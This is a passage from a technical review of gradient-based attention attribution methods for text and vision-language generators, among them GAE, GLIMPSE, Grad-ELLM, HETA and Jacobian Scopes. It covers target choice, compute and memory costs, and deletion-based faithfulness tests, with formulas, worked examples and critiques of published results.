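| Log-probability of "Paris" | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Lyon" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Log-probability, if "Paris" had 0.99, "Lyon" 0.008 and "a" 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

The logit favours "city", which supports any city name, while the other targets favour "capital", which distinguishes Paris from Lyon. With the logit as the target, an entry that raised every logit equally would get a positive score, even though it would leave the probabilities unchanged. The log-probability avoids this, but in the last row its gradients are about 40 times smaller than before. This mostly doesn't matter within a single step, except that GAE's product over layers depends on the scale of the output.

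A difference between two logits has neither problem. It equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the common denominator cancels, and it doesn't shrink when the model is confident. It does need a second token for comparison, and natural choices are the runner-up or, when the model has made an error, the correct token. The heatmap then explains only why the model preferred one token to the other.

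When many continuations are plausible, any single token is a somewhat arbitrary target. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a line from Dante with no word-for-word English translation. LLaMA 3.2 spread its probability over several words, each starting a different phrase. Explaining one of these words reveals little about which Italian words shaped the translation. The paper's Fisher Scope instead finds the direction in which a small change to the final vector would most alter the whole distribution, and measures how strongly each input token can push the vector that way. Its Temperature Scope targets the length of the final vector. Lengthening the vector without changing its direction makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so this target relates to the model's confidence.

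All of these targets need only one backward pass per prediction. In tests that removed tokens, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did significantly better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Liu and colleagues differentiate with respect to the token embeddings rather than the attention maps, but one could use their targets for gradient-weighted attention too. The Fisher direction would need some care because it is an eigenvector, so its opposite is equally valid. Liu and colleagues take the length of the gradient, which is the same for both directions, but GAE removes negative products, so the two directions would produce different heatmaps.

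Studies of text generators have often chosen the logit as the quantity to explain. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, which explains the logit of the next token. GLIMPSE (Shen, 2025), a method for models that take images and text as input, does the same for every token of an answer.

### From steps to a whole answer

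The log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

There are two obvious ways to score a prompt token for the whole answer. One is to differentiate this sum in a single backward pass and build one heatmap. The other is to build a heatmap for each output token and add them up. Without the removal of negative products, and with the layers added rather than multiplied, both would give an attention entry the same total. GAE's filter makes them differ. With ∇ₜ for the gradient at step t, an entry gets

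$$\Big(\sum_t A \odot \nabla_t\Big)^{+} \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_t \big(A \odot \nabla_t\big)^{+}$$

If an attention weight is 0.5 and its gradients at two steps are 0.3 and −0.3, the single pass gives 0 and the separate maps sum to 0.15. The sum is never less than the single-pass value, and it is greater whenever an entry raises the score of one output token and lowers that of another.

The better choice depends on the purpose. If the entry had no effect on the answer's total log-probability, 0 is the right score, and it will do better on a test that deletes prompt tokens and measures the answer's probability. Someone who wants to know which words shaped the answer may prefer the separate maps, because a word that raised the first token's probability and lowered the second's did affect the text. But when separate maps are added over a long answer, every step contributes positive noise that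 no later step can cancel.

A single pass also makes the readout row harder to choose. Each output token has its own predicting position, so one would have to add several rows of R. But the vector at an early predicting position also affects later predictions. If information from a prompt token reaches the second predicting position through the first, then with the summed target, the first row already includes that information's contribution to the second output token. The second row includes it again, because GAE multiplies the two steps. Separate backward passes avoid this because each has only one target and one row.

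LRP does not require this choice, because one pass on the summed target gives exactly the sum of the separate passes. This holds because its scores keep their signs and, for given activations, each rule distributes relevance in fixed proportions.

Even with separate maps, one has to decide how much each output token should count. Deiseroth and colleagues took the plain average over an answer's tokens when they applied one of Chefer, Gur and Wolf's methods to text generators. If the target is a log-probability, the factor 1 − p has already weighted the tokens. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99, so predictable words such as the "of" in "capital of France" count for almost nothing. Shen instead uses logits as targets and gives more weight to tokens the model is more confident in. An answer's heatmap can therefore depend mainly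 on its surprising words or on its predictable ones. Another option is to scale every map to the same total, but this gives a comma as much weight as a name.

### Compute and memory

Computing a separate map for each output token takes one forward pass over the whole text, then one backward pass per output token. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so explaining an answer of 500 tokens takes about as much as 1,000 forward passes over texts of that length. AtMan needs a forward pass for every input token it suppresses, but each pass measures the effect on all output tokens. Gradients therefore take much less computation than suppression for a short answer to a long document, but more for a long answer to a short prompt.

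Memory is often the tighter limit. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads that reads 4,096 tokens has

$$32 \times 32 \times 4096^2 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{10}$$

attention weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 34 GB, and their gradients take up as much again if the software keeps them all. Half of the entries are zeros from the causal mask, but ordinary code stores those too. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the total, to about 137 GB for the maps alone.

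Deiseroth and colleagues tested the memory use of a gradient method on a single 80 GB graphics processor, using texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. The method needed more than twice as much memory as a plain forward pass and ran out of memory on the longer texts and larger models. In another test, with prompts averaging 165 tokens, it could not handle a model with 34 billion parameters within 80 GB, even with memory optimisations. AtMan stayed within the limit but took about ten times as long, with a total computing time of one to three seconds.

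GAE needs less memory than these figures suggest, because it uses only the readout row of the final matrix. The computation starts with a row r that has a 1 at the predicting position and zeros elsewhere, and updates it with r ← r + rĀ for each layer, from the last to the first. This gives the same scores as the full product and follows the order in which a backward pass reaches the layers. The software can therefore recompute one layer's maps, use them and discard them. In the example, one layer's maps take up about 1.1 GB, and their gradients take up the same amount.

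The remaining obstacle is that fast attention implementations such as FlashAttention never store a complete attention map. They process the queries and keys in small blocks, keep a running total for the softmax and return only the heads' outputs. In the backward pass they recompute each block and return gradients for the queries, keys and values. The gradient with respect to the attention weights exists only briefly inside a block, so attribution software has no stored map or gradient to read.

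Switching to ordinary attention code solves this, as in the application of GAE to pictures of rock, but the program then has to store the full maps again. The formula for the gradient allows a method that uses less memory. Since ∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ, a program can compute the map's gradient from the gradient at each head's output and the value vectors, and it can recompute the attention weights from the queries and keys. All four grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. For the same model, with vectors of 4,096 numbers split among the 32 heads, they take up about 4.3 GB across all layers. The program could then form the products block by block and add them to r without ever holding a complete map.

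## Methods for language and vision-language generators

GLIMPSE, a method from June 2025, adapts GAE to models that write answers to questions about images. A variant used to study counting also relies on attention gradients, as does Grad-ELLM, a method for language models, but these two trace fewer layers or none. Two methods from 2026, Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA) and Jacobian Scopes, use gradients in other ways.

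### How GLIMPSE builds a map for an answer

Shen designed GLIMPSE for models that put image tokens, prompt tokens and answer tokens into one causal sequence. A single attention map then covers all three, so the method doesn't need GAE's rules for cross-attention. GLIMPSE takes the logit of one answer token as the target score, builds a heatmap for that token and repeats this for every other token in the answer. A reasoning text of 10,000 tokens would therefore require 10,000 backward passes.

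In each layer, GLIMPSE multiplies the attention weights by their positive gradients, as GAE does. It then takes a weighted average over the heads and normalises the rows:

$$G_h = (\nabla A_h \odot A_h)^{+}, \qquad w_h = \mathrm{softmax}_h\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} G_h(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} (\nabla A_h(i,j))^{+}}\right), \qquad E = \mathrm{rownorm}\Big(\sum_h w_h G_h\Big)$$

The fraction is the head's average attention weight, weighted by its positive gradients. It is high when a head concentrates its attention on positions that help the prediction. In the invented film review, it is 0.87/4.1 = 0.21 for head 1 and 0.4/1.2 = 0.33 for head 2. With λ = 0.5, Shen's setting, the heads get weights of 0.44 and 0.56. Head 2 gets more weight even though head 1's positive products add up to more than twice as much, because the fraction measures how well a head's attention matches its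 gradients, not how much the head contributed.

This makes little difference in the example. After normalisation, "awful", "film" and [SEP] get 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, compared with 0.87, 0.08 and 0.06 for a plain average. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so at this setting no head can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another.

GLIMPSE also weights the layers before combining them:

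$$\alpha_l \propto \Big\|\sum_h \nabla A_h^{(l)}\Big\|_1\, e^{\lambda_d l}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_l E_l)\,R$$

The weights αₗ sum to one and depend on the total size of each layer's gradients and on a depth prior that favours later layers, which Shen expects to represent meaning better. With λ_d = 0.2, the prior for each layer is 1.22 times that for the layer below. In a deep model, the last 12 layers hold 91% of the prior weight and the last 20 hold 98%. GLIMPSE propagates relevance through every layer, but the early layers contribute very little unless their gradients are very large.

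The printed update includes the identity matrix twice, because the R term already contains the old relevance and the bracket adds it again. Code that implements the formula as printed would give attention half the intended weight relative to the residual connection.

Each row of E contains shares, so multiplying maps from different layers makes more sense than in GAE, although the residual connection still has a fixed weight that may be wrong. The products also matter more than GAE's did on ViT-base. If the depth prior alone set the layer weights, the products could supply about a fifth of the relevance that attention adds to a row, or nearly two fifths if the identity is counted once.

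Shen's formulas index each row of R by the answer token, but a working implementation has to use the row for the position before that token.

To combine the token maps into one image map, GLIMPSE gives each answer token a weight:

$$\text{image map} = \sum_t \beta_t\, R(t, \text{image}), \qquad \beta_t \propto p_t\, a_t$$

Here pₜ is the token's probability and aₜ is the average relevance of the prompt tokens to it. Suppose the answer is "a clay court", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.95 and prompt relevances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02. The products are 0.009, 0.024 and 0.019, so the three words get weights of 0.17, 0.46 and 0.37. For the map over the prompt, the method replaces aₜ with the average relevance of the image tokens.

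The image map therefore favours regions behind words that respond to the question and have a high probability. In one of Shen's examples, a model describing some dishes mentions noodles that aren't there. The word has a low probability, so its heatmap hardly affects the combined one. This gives a clearer picture of the answer as a whole, but someone investigating the error would have to look at the map for "noodles" separately. Similarly, a detail the question didn't ask for may depend heavily on the image but have little effect on the combined map.

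GLIMPSE also scores each word of the answer by the geometric mean of its weights in the two maps. For display, it can shift credit from function words such as "is" to the content words that follow. Shen omits this step from the image map because function words can decisively affect what comes next.

### Results for GLIMPSE

Shen tested GLIMPSE on one model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. The first experiment used open-ended questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset with heatmaps of the image regions that people attended to when answering. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales a method's heatmap to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the 5% of locations with the most human attention. The table also gives the rank correlation between the method's heatmap and the human heatmap, and includes results for two reduced versions of GLIMPSE.

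| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| GAE, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| GLIMPSE, equal token weights | 0.780 | 0.182 |
| GLIMPSE, no depth prior | −0.210 | −0.167 |

The depth prior had by far the largest effect. Without it, GLIMPSE did as badly as GAE applied to every layer, even though GLIMPSE kept its head weights and normalised rows. Shen attributes this to noise from the early layers. Keeping only the last 38 layers barely lowered the NSS, to 1.011, as expected, since the prior gives the other layers little weight. Replacing the head weights with a plain average reduced the NSS to 0.950.

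GLIMPSE's lead in rank correlation comes mostly from its token weights. The other methods all averaged equally over the answer's tokens, and with equal weights GLIMPSE scores 0.182, close to GAE's 0.171 on the last 12 layers. One could apply the same token weights to GAE, but Shen did not test this.

Shen uses the positive correlation to dispute earlier work that found a correlation of −0.20 with a perturbation-based method and concluded that such models use different regions from people. The comparison is weak because the two experiments used different models and possibly different questions. GLIMPSE's correlation also changes sign when the depth prior is removed, and Shen reports the settings that scored best. Because the agreement with people depends so much on one parameter, it is weak evidence of which regions the model uses.

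The second experiment is closer to a test of faithfulness. Shen removed the highest-scoring image patches (deletion), or restored them to a blurred image (insertion), and measured how likely the model was to give its original answer, on a scale from 0 for the blurred image to 1 for the intact one. Lower values are better for deletion and higher values for insertion.

| Method | Deletion, top 5% | Deletion, top 30% | Insertion, top 5% | Insertion, top 30% |
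|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 0.904 | 0.723 | 0.081 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.251 |
| GAE, last 12 layers | 0.937 | 0.719 | −0.005 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 | 0.617 | 0.134 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | 0.852 | 0.589 | 0.149 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE clearly beats the other attribution methods, but the human heatmaps do better still, even though they contain no information about the model. Shen treats the human heatmaps as an approximation of an ideal explanation. The test may instead mainly reward covering the object in question, which a person can do without knowing how the model works. Compact human heatmaps may also remove an object completely, whereas scattered patches leave enough of it to recognise.

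The individual maps can still suggest why the model made an error. When it called a men's restroom unisex, GLIMPSE highlighted the sinks and gave little relevance to the urinals. The model plausibly relied too much on the sinks, which one could check by covering them and asking again.

### A lighter version for counting

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, use a simpler method that they call layer-wise propagation of visual attention. Instead of one logit, they differentiate the cross-entropy loss on a chosen set of answer tokens, in a single backward pass. They multiply attention by the positive gradients, average over heads to get a map H for each layer, and then compute

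$$M^{(l)} = \mathrm{rownorm}\big(H^{(l)} + I\big), \qquad C = M^{(L)} M^{(L-1)} \cdots M^{(L-K+1)}$$

The product covers only the last K layers, which makes it faster and more stable. The row of C for an output token gives that token's heatmap.

The sign in the published formula looks wrong. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the token, so a positive gradient of the loss means more attention would make the token less likely. If the gradient of the log-probability with respect to an attention weight is 0.35, the gradient of the loss is −0.35, and the filter removes it. Code that followed the formula would highlight evidence against the number the model gave. Sengupta and colleagues describe the map as showing what was useful for the prediction, which would require the opposite sign.

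Adding the identity before normalising also makes the result depend on the scale of the gradients. If the entries in a row of H add up to 0.05, then 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the relevance stays where it is. As the model becomes more confident of its answer, the gradients shrink and M approaches the identity matrix. The products of different layers then become negligible, and the heatmap is close to a plain sum over the last K layers.

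If someone selects several answer tokens, the single backward pass also mixes credit for later tokens into the rows of earlier ones. GLIMPSE avoids this by running separate passes.

Both methods trace the output back only to the image tokens that enter the language model. The image encoder has usually already mixed information between patches, so evidence credited to one patch may have come from another.

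Sengupta and colleagues used the maps to study why models miscount simple shapes. They made the prompts increasingly specific, from "count the objects" to descriptions of colour, pattern and shape, and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped with the objects. On patterned backgrounds, naming the objects' colour and shape increased the overlap for both Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Kimi-VL. The counts improved too. Naming the colour reduced Qwen's average relative error from 0.638 to 0.205.

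With patterned objects, greater overlap between relevance and the objects did not ensure accurate counts. More specific prompts again increased the overlap, but Kimi-VL's counting error rose from 0.076 with the general prompt to 0.174 with the most detailed one. The prompts affected the overlap in much the same way in images with fewer than 10 objects and in those with more than 30, although the models counted far worse in the crowded images.

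Sengupta and colleagues did not test whether removing the highlighted patches changes the answer. They did alter the attention weights directly, using object outlines from a segmentation model. In the last layers, doubling the attention to objects and halving it elsewhere lowered the error of Qwen3-VL 8B from 0.08 to 0.07 but made no difference for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. These experiments used the outlines instead of the relevance maps, so they provide no evidence for the maps.

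### Grad-ELLM

Grad-ELLM (January 2026) adapts Grad-ECLIP to text generation. Grad-ECLIP explains CLIP's match score for an image and a text. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, it combines gradients, which show the importance of each vector component, with softened attention weights, which show the importance of each token. Grad-ELLM replaces the match score with the logit of the next token and repeats the calculation at every decoding step.

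Let o be the attention output at the predicting position, y the logit and vᵢ the value vector of token i. In each layer, token i gets

$$H_i = \Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)^{+}$$

where c runs over the components of the vectors and λᵢ is the token's weight. If λᵢ is the ordinary softmax weight, the sum is Aᵢ(g · vᵢ), the estimate of the message from token i that attention times gradient also gives. The original form of Grad-ELLM is therefore attention times gradient, restricted to the readout row. Its heatmap adds H over a chosen number of layers.

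The remaining difference from GAE's single-layer terms is that Grad-ELLM adds the components before setting negative values to zero. The formula has no index for heads, but if the sum includes every head's components, helpful and harmful messages from the same token can cancel. In the film review, the products for "film" add up to −0.1, so Grad-ELLM would set its score to zero, whereas GAE ranked it above [SEP]. Values cancel only within a layer, so a token that helps in one layer and hurts in the next keeps only the helpful part.

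The paper derives its formula by treating the logit as the sum of every layer's attention output, each projected directly onto the vocabulary. This leaves out the feed-forward networks. The final formula doesn't require a simplification this strong, because a backward pass from the logit to an attention output goes through all the feed-forward networks and attention layers above it.

The version of Grad-ELLM that the paper recommends replaces the softmax weights. It takes the query–key scores and rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This can change the weights a great deal:

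| Query–key scores | Softmax weights | Min–max weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

In the top row, the middle token supplied less than 1% of the head's output but gets half the weight of the leading token. In the bottom row, the last token received almost a third of the attention but gets no weight at all. The paper makes this change because softmax is often so peaked that one token gets nearly all the credit. Softer weights can reveal other tokens that resemble that token and probably contain similar information.

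With these weights, the score no longer estimates how much a token's message added to the logit, and a token can score highly even if the model barely used its message. This makes Grad-ELLM more like LeGrad, where a token can score highly because attending to it more would raise the logit. In the paper's own deletion and insertion tests, the softmax weights did better on average with Llama and about equally well with Mistral.

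Grad-ELLM also doesn't trace information through lower layers. It credits the position that the predicting position attends to, even if the information there came from another token. For a head like the one in the HeadVis example, it would credit the word "a" instead of the name of the Zambian charity, which supplied the information. LRP could trace the relevance back to the name.

The loss compared with GAE may be smaller than it seems, since GAE hardly traced anything on ViT-base either. But Cui and Fan did not test any text generators, and the larger products in a deep model could make more of a difference.

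The method takes little compute because it is restricted to one row. It needs only the scores of the predicting position, the value vectors and the gradient at the attention output, and the size of each grows in proportion to the length of the text. A heatmap for a film review took 0.32 seconds with Llama-3.1 8B, compared with 0.31 seconds for raw attention and 45.2 seconds for a method that removes the value vectors one token at a time.

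The user still has to choose the number of layers. The paper tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and, for each model and dataset, selected the number that scored best on the same measures it then used to compare methods. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage in the comparison. Someone explaining a new kind of text would have no such scores to guide the choice.

### Second derivatives and masking

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that attention weights don't show what affected the output and that first-order gradients miss saturated effects. Multiplying attention weights by gradients, as GAE does, at least partly answers the first objection, but the second still applies.

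HETA scores the influence of token i on the prediction at position T with three quantities:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Mᵢ is a form of attention rollout that follows only paths to the predicting position and weights them by the size of the value vectors. Its values sum to one over the tokens. Sᵢ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. Iᵢ measures how far the model's whole predicted distribution moves when the token is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Pramanik and colleagues set β and γ to 0.5.

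The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, is too large to compute. With 512 tokens and embeddings of length 4,096, it would have more than 4 trillion entries. HETA instead multiplies it by random vectors of 1s and −1s, which needs only extra backward passes, and averages the magnitudes of the results. Pramanik and colleagues also use a low-rank approximation within windows of 512 tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they compute the second-order terms only in the last six layers.

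The second derivative helps at a peak or in a valley, where the gradient is zero but the curvature isn't, but it doesn't solve saturation in general. Pramanik and colleagues give the example f(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is almost flat for very negative z. At z = −10, the first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005. Raising z from −10 to 5 increases f by about 5, but the first- and second-order terms together predict an increase of less than 0.01.

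HETA's curvature term also leaves out interactions between tokens, because the formula keeps only the part of the Hessian that belongs to one token's own embedding. For F = x₁x₂, the second derivative with respect to either input alone is zero, so both inputs would get a curvature score of zero even though the output depends entirely on their combination. Masking does capture such effects, because setting x₁ to zero removes the whole output. Of HETA's components, the masking term most directly addresses the objection to gradients, but it requires a forward pass for every token.

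The factor M can undo this, because a token that gets little weight from rollout has a low final score however much masking it changes the prediction. In deep models with a causal mask, rollout also puts more and more weight on the first tokens. The small value vectors of an attention sink should reduce its score, but they don't restore the weight that other tokens lost. The scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a token supported the prediction or counted against it.

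HETA's reported results are very strong in tests that remove tokens at random, with high-scoring tokens the most likely to be removed. On texts where a distracting passage separates two related words, it reached 10.3 on GPT-J and 9.9 on Llama 3.1, while the next-best methods scored 2.05 and 1.55. These results call for caution because HETA masks tokens to compute its scores, so the test resembles part of the method. Unadjusted tests of this kind can also reward a method simply for giving tokens higher scores on average, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out.

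Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 texts that join a passage from a story to a science passage and a question about the science. They score each method by subtracting its attribution to the story from its attribution to the evidence in the science passage. On Llama 3.1, HETA scored 5.10 and ReAGent, which repeatedly replaces words, scored 3.78, while integrated gradients and attention rollout scored below zero. Scores above 1 don't fit the stated definition, because the attributions in each text sum to 1 and the difference cannot exceed that. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking labeled the evidence, although the paper in places calls the labels human annotations.

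Removing any component made HETA worse in the ablations. But the comparison includes no method that multiplies attention by its gradient, so it doesn't show how much the second derivatives and masking add to GAE or Grad-ELLM. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower, uses more memory and handles long texts less efficiently.

### Gradients at the embeddings

Jacobian Scopes avoid the problem of combining heads and layers altogether. Liu and colleagues regard attention-based scores as potentially misleading because they don't directly measure the effect of a token on the output. They differentiate with respect to the input embeddings instead. With h as the final vector at the predicting position and xⱼ as the embedding of token j, the influence of that token is

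$$\mathrm{Influence}_j = \Big\|\,v^{T}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\Big\|_2$$

The vector v selects the aspect of the prediction to explain. The result is the largest change along v that a tiny, fixed-size change to the embedding could cause. The derivative includes every route through attention, feed-forward networks and residual connections. The method has no layer weights to set and no relevance matrix to propagate.

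The Semantic Scope uses the vector that turns h into the logit of a chosen token, so its score is the length of that logit's gradient. For an invented description of a person, it attributed the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". The score measures sensitivity rather than contribution. The method doesn't multiply the gradient by the embedding, and the score has no sign and doesn't measure what would happen if the input token were absent.

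The Fisher Scope needs no target token. A natural measure of a change in the whole distribution is the KL divergence, but its gradient is zero at the original input, where the divergence is at its minimum. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which they can calculate from the probabilities p and the matrix W that turns h into logits:

$$F = W^{T}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{T}\big)\,W$$

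The direction v is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. In the earlier example, "The capital city of France is", the probabilities were 0.6 for "Paris", 0.3 for "Lyon" and 0.1 for "a". If the three logits are treated as the final vector, the leading direction is (1, −0.90, −0.10), which is almost exactly the contrast between "Paris" and "Lyon". The gradient of the attention entries in this direction is 0.39 for "city" and 0.95 for "capital". The method thus picks out "capital", the word that decides between the two most likely answers, without anyone having to specify those answers.

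This curvature differs from HETA's because Liu and colleagues take second derivatives only of the step from h to the probabilities, where an exact formula exists, and treat the rest of the network as linear. Their method therefore needs no extra passes, but it can't detect an effect that saturates inside the network. Using 256 directions instead of one improved the results only slightly and multiplied the number of backward passes by 256.

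The Scopes were tested by replacing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measuring the change in the correct token's log-probability. The table gives the average change for the larger model in each of three families, and more negative values are better. The task in LAMBADA is to predict the last word of a passage, and IWSLT is a set of German-to-English translations.

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA / IWSLT | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA / IWSLT | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA / IWSLT |
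|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.23 / −0.19 | −0.29 / −0.20 | −0.29 / −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 / −0.61 | −1.39 / −1.12 | −1.50 / −1.34 |
| Gradient × input | −1.12 / −0.77 | −1.39 / −1.11 | −1.70 / −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 / −0.78 | −1.34 / −1.01 | −1.78 / −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 / −0.76 | −1.55 / −1.20 | −1.78 / −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 / −0.80 | −1.41 / −1.15 | −1.81 / −1.20 |

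Most of the improvements over gradient times input are small. The Fisher and Temperature Scopes still do surprisingly well, given that the test measures the probability of one token and neither method uses that token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the context words that shift the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. The results support using these two methods when no single continuation is the right one. The comparison includes no attention-based method, so it doesn't show that embedding gradients are better than attention gradients.

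Integrated gradients performed best on Gemma-3 4B for translation. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's architecture is the reason. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so gradients for distant German words may behave differently from those for nearby English ones.

Ignoring the architecture also makes some heatmaps hard to interpret. Given a series of numbers from a chaotic system, LLaMA-3.2 was most sensitive to earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. For a random walk, which has no recurring patterns, it relied more on recent numbers, but the first tokens also scored highly. Liu and colleagues attribute those scores to the attention sink. Differentiating with respect to the embeddings therefore doesn't remove the sink from the heatmap, and without the attention maps, readers can't tell how much it contributes to a first token's score.

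## Testing the scores on generated text

A deletion test on a classifier removes the highest-scoring tokens and records how far accuracy falls. Generated text has no single accuracy score, because the model computes a new probability distribution at every decoding step and several answers to a prompt may be acceptable. After a deletion, the model may also write a different text that can't be matched to the original word by word.

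One solution is to hold the original answer fixed. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, had models write one answer to each question about an image. They then removed parts of the input and measured how probable the same answer still was:

$$f = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here x′ is the damaged input and n is the number of answer tokens, so f is the geometric mean of their probabilities. A drop in one token's probability therefore lowers f less when the answer is longer. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 and a deletion lowers one token's probability to 0.01. In a four-token answer f falls from 0.90 to 0.29, but in a 100-token answer it falls only to 0.86.

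Keeping the answer fixed also hides part of a deletion's effect. In the earlier example, the model answered a question about the Louvre with "France. Its capital is Paris." Deleting "Louvre" from the question should make "France" less likely, but "Paris" stays probable because the model still reads "France" before it.

### Soft masking

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted two measures from classifiers to text generators. Ordinary deletion tests use only the order of the scores, but these measures also use their size. Each token needs a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each component of a token's embedding with probability sᵢ and sets the others to zero. The comprehensiveness test instead sets each component to zero with probability sᵢ.

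Zhao and Shan first tried measuring the fall in the chosen token's probability. That probability was so sensitive to masking that the fall was often about as large as the original probability, which makes it hard to tell a good set of scores from a bad one. They switched to the Hellinger distance between the whole output distributions before and after masking:

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{q_k}\big)^2}$$

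The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let Δ₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero, Δ_keep the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and Δ_remove the distance when they tend to go. Soft normalised sufficiency (Soft-NS) and soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) are then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

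Higher scores are better on both measures, whereas lower scores are better on ERASER's sufficiency measure. For longer outputs, Zhao and Shan calculate the measures at every fifth token and average the results.

The Hellinger distance can rise even when the probability of the token that a heatmap explains stays the same. After "The capital city of France is", the invented probabilities were 0.6 for "Paris", 0.3 for "Lyon" and 0.1 for "a". If masking swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Lyon", the distance is 0.23. Swapping those of "Lyon" and "a" also gives 0.23, although "Paris" is as likely as before. A heatmap that correctly explains "Paris" can therefore score worse for assigning little relevance to a word that affects only the probabilities of other tokens.

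Zhao and Shan's attribution method, ReAGent, needs no gradients or attention maps. It starts with random scores, then repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words predicted by RoBERTa, a smaller language model. If the target token's probability falls, the replaced tokens' scores rise and all other scores fall. For a drop of 0.4, each running score changes by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The process stops when the model ranks the target among its top three predictions even with the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens replaced.

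ReAGent did far better than seven established methods on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The results are on a logarithmic scale where random scores get 0. For LongRA, a dataset of related word pairs such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", ReAGent's average Soft-NC was 5.40, and the next best was integrated gradients with 1.87. Attention rollout was close to random on all three datasets. None of the seven methods multiplies attention by gradients.

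### The advantage of high scores

In *Grad-ELLM* (later revised and retitled *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*), Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in both measures. A method that gives words higher scores on average keeps more of them in the sufficiency test and removes more of them in the comprehensiveness test, which improves its results on both.

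Suppose a model's prediction for "truly awful film" depends only on "awful". The output doesn't change as long as that word is present, and removing it gives the same output as a blank text. If the test keeps or removes whole words, as Huang and Chan's does, the expected Soft-NS and Soft-NC both equal the score of "awful". The table compares three invented sets of scores.

| Scores for awful, truly, film | Expected words kept | Soft-NS and Soft-NC | Same, after correction to 50% |
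|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The scores in the second row are half those in the first and rank the words identically, but their result is half as large. The scores in the third row are constant, so they contain no information about the text, yet they get a better result than either of the other two.

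The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average matches a target share π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where m is the number of words. For π = 0.5, the powers in the example are about 1.47, 0.56 and 13.5, and each method then keeps 1.5 words on average. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with three random maskings each, and report the area under the curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

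In the example, the constant scores now correctly come last. But the halved scores still do worse than the originals, because raising scores to a power doesn't undo the halving, so the comparison still depends on how each method's scores were scaled to the range from 0 to 1.

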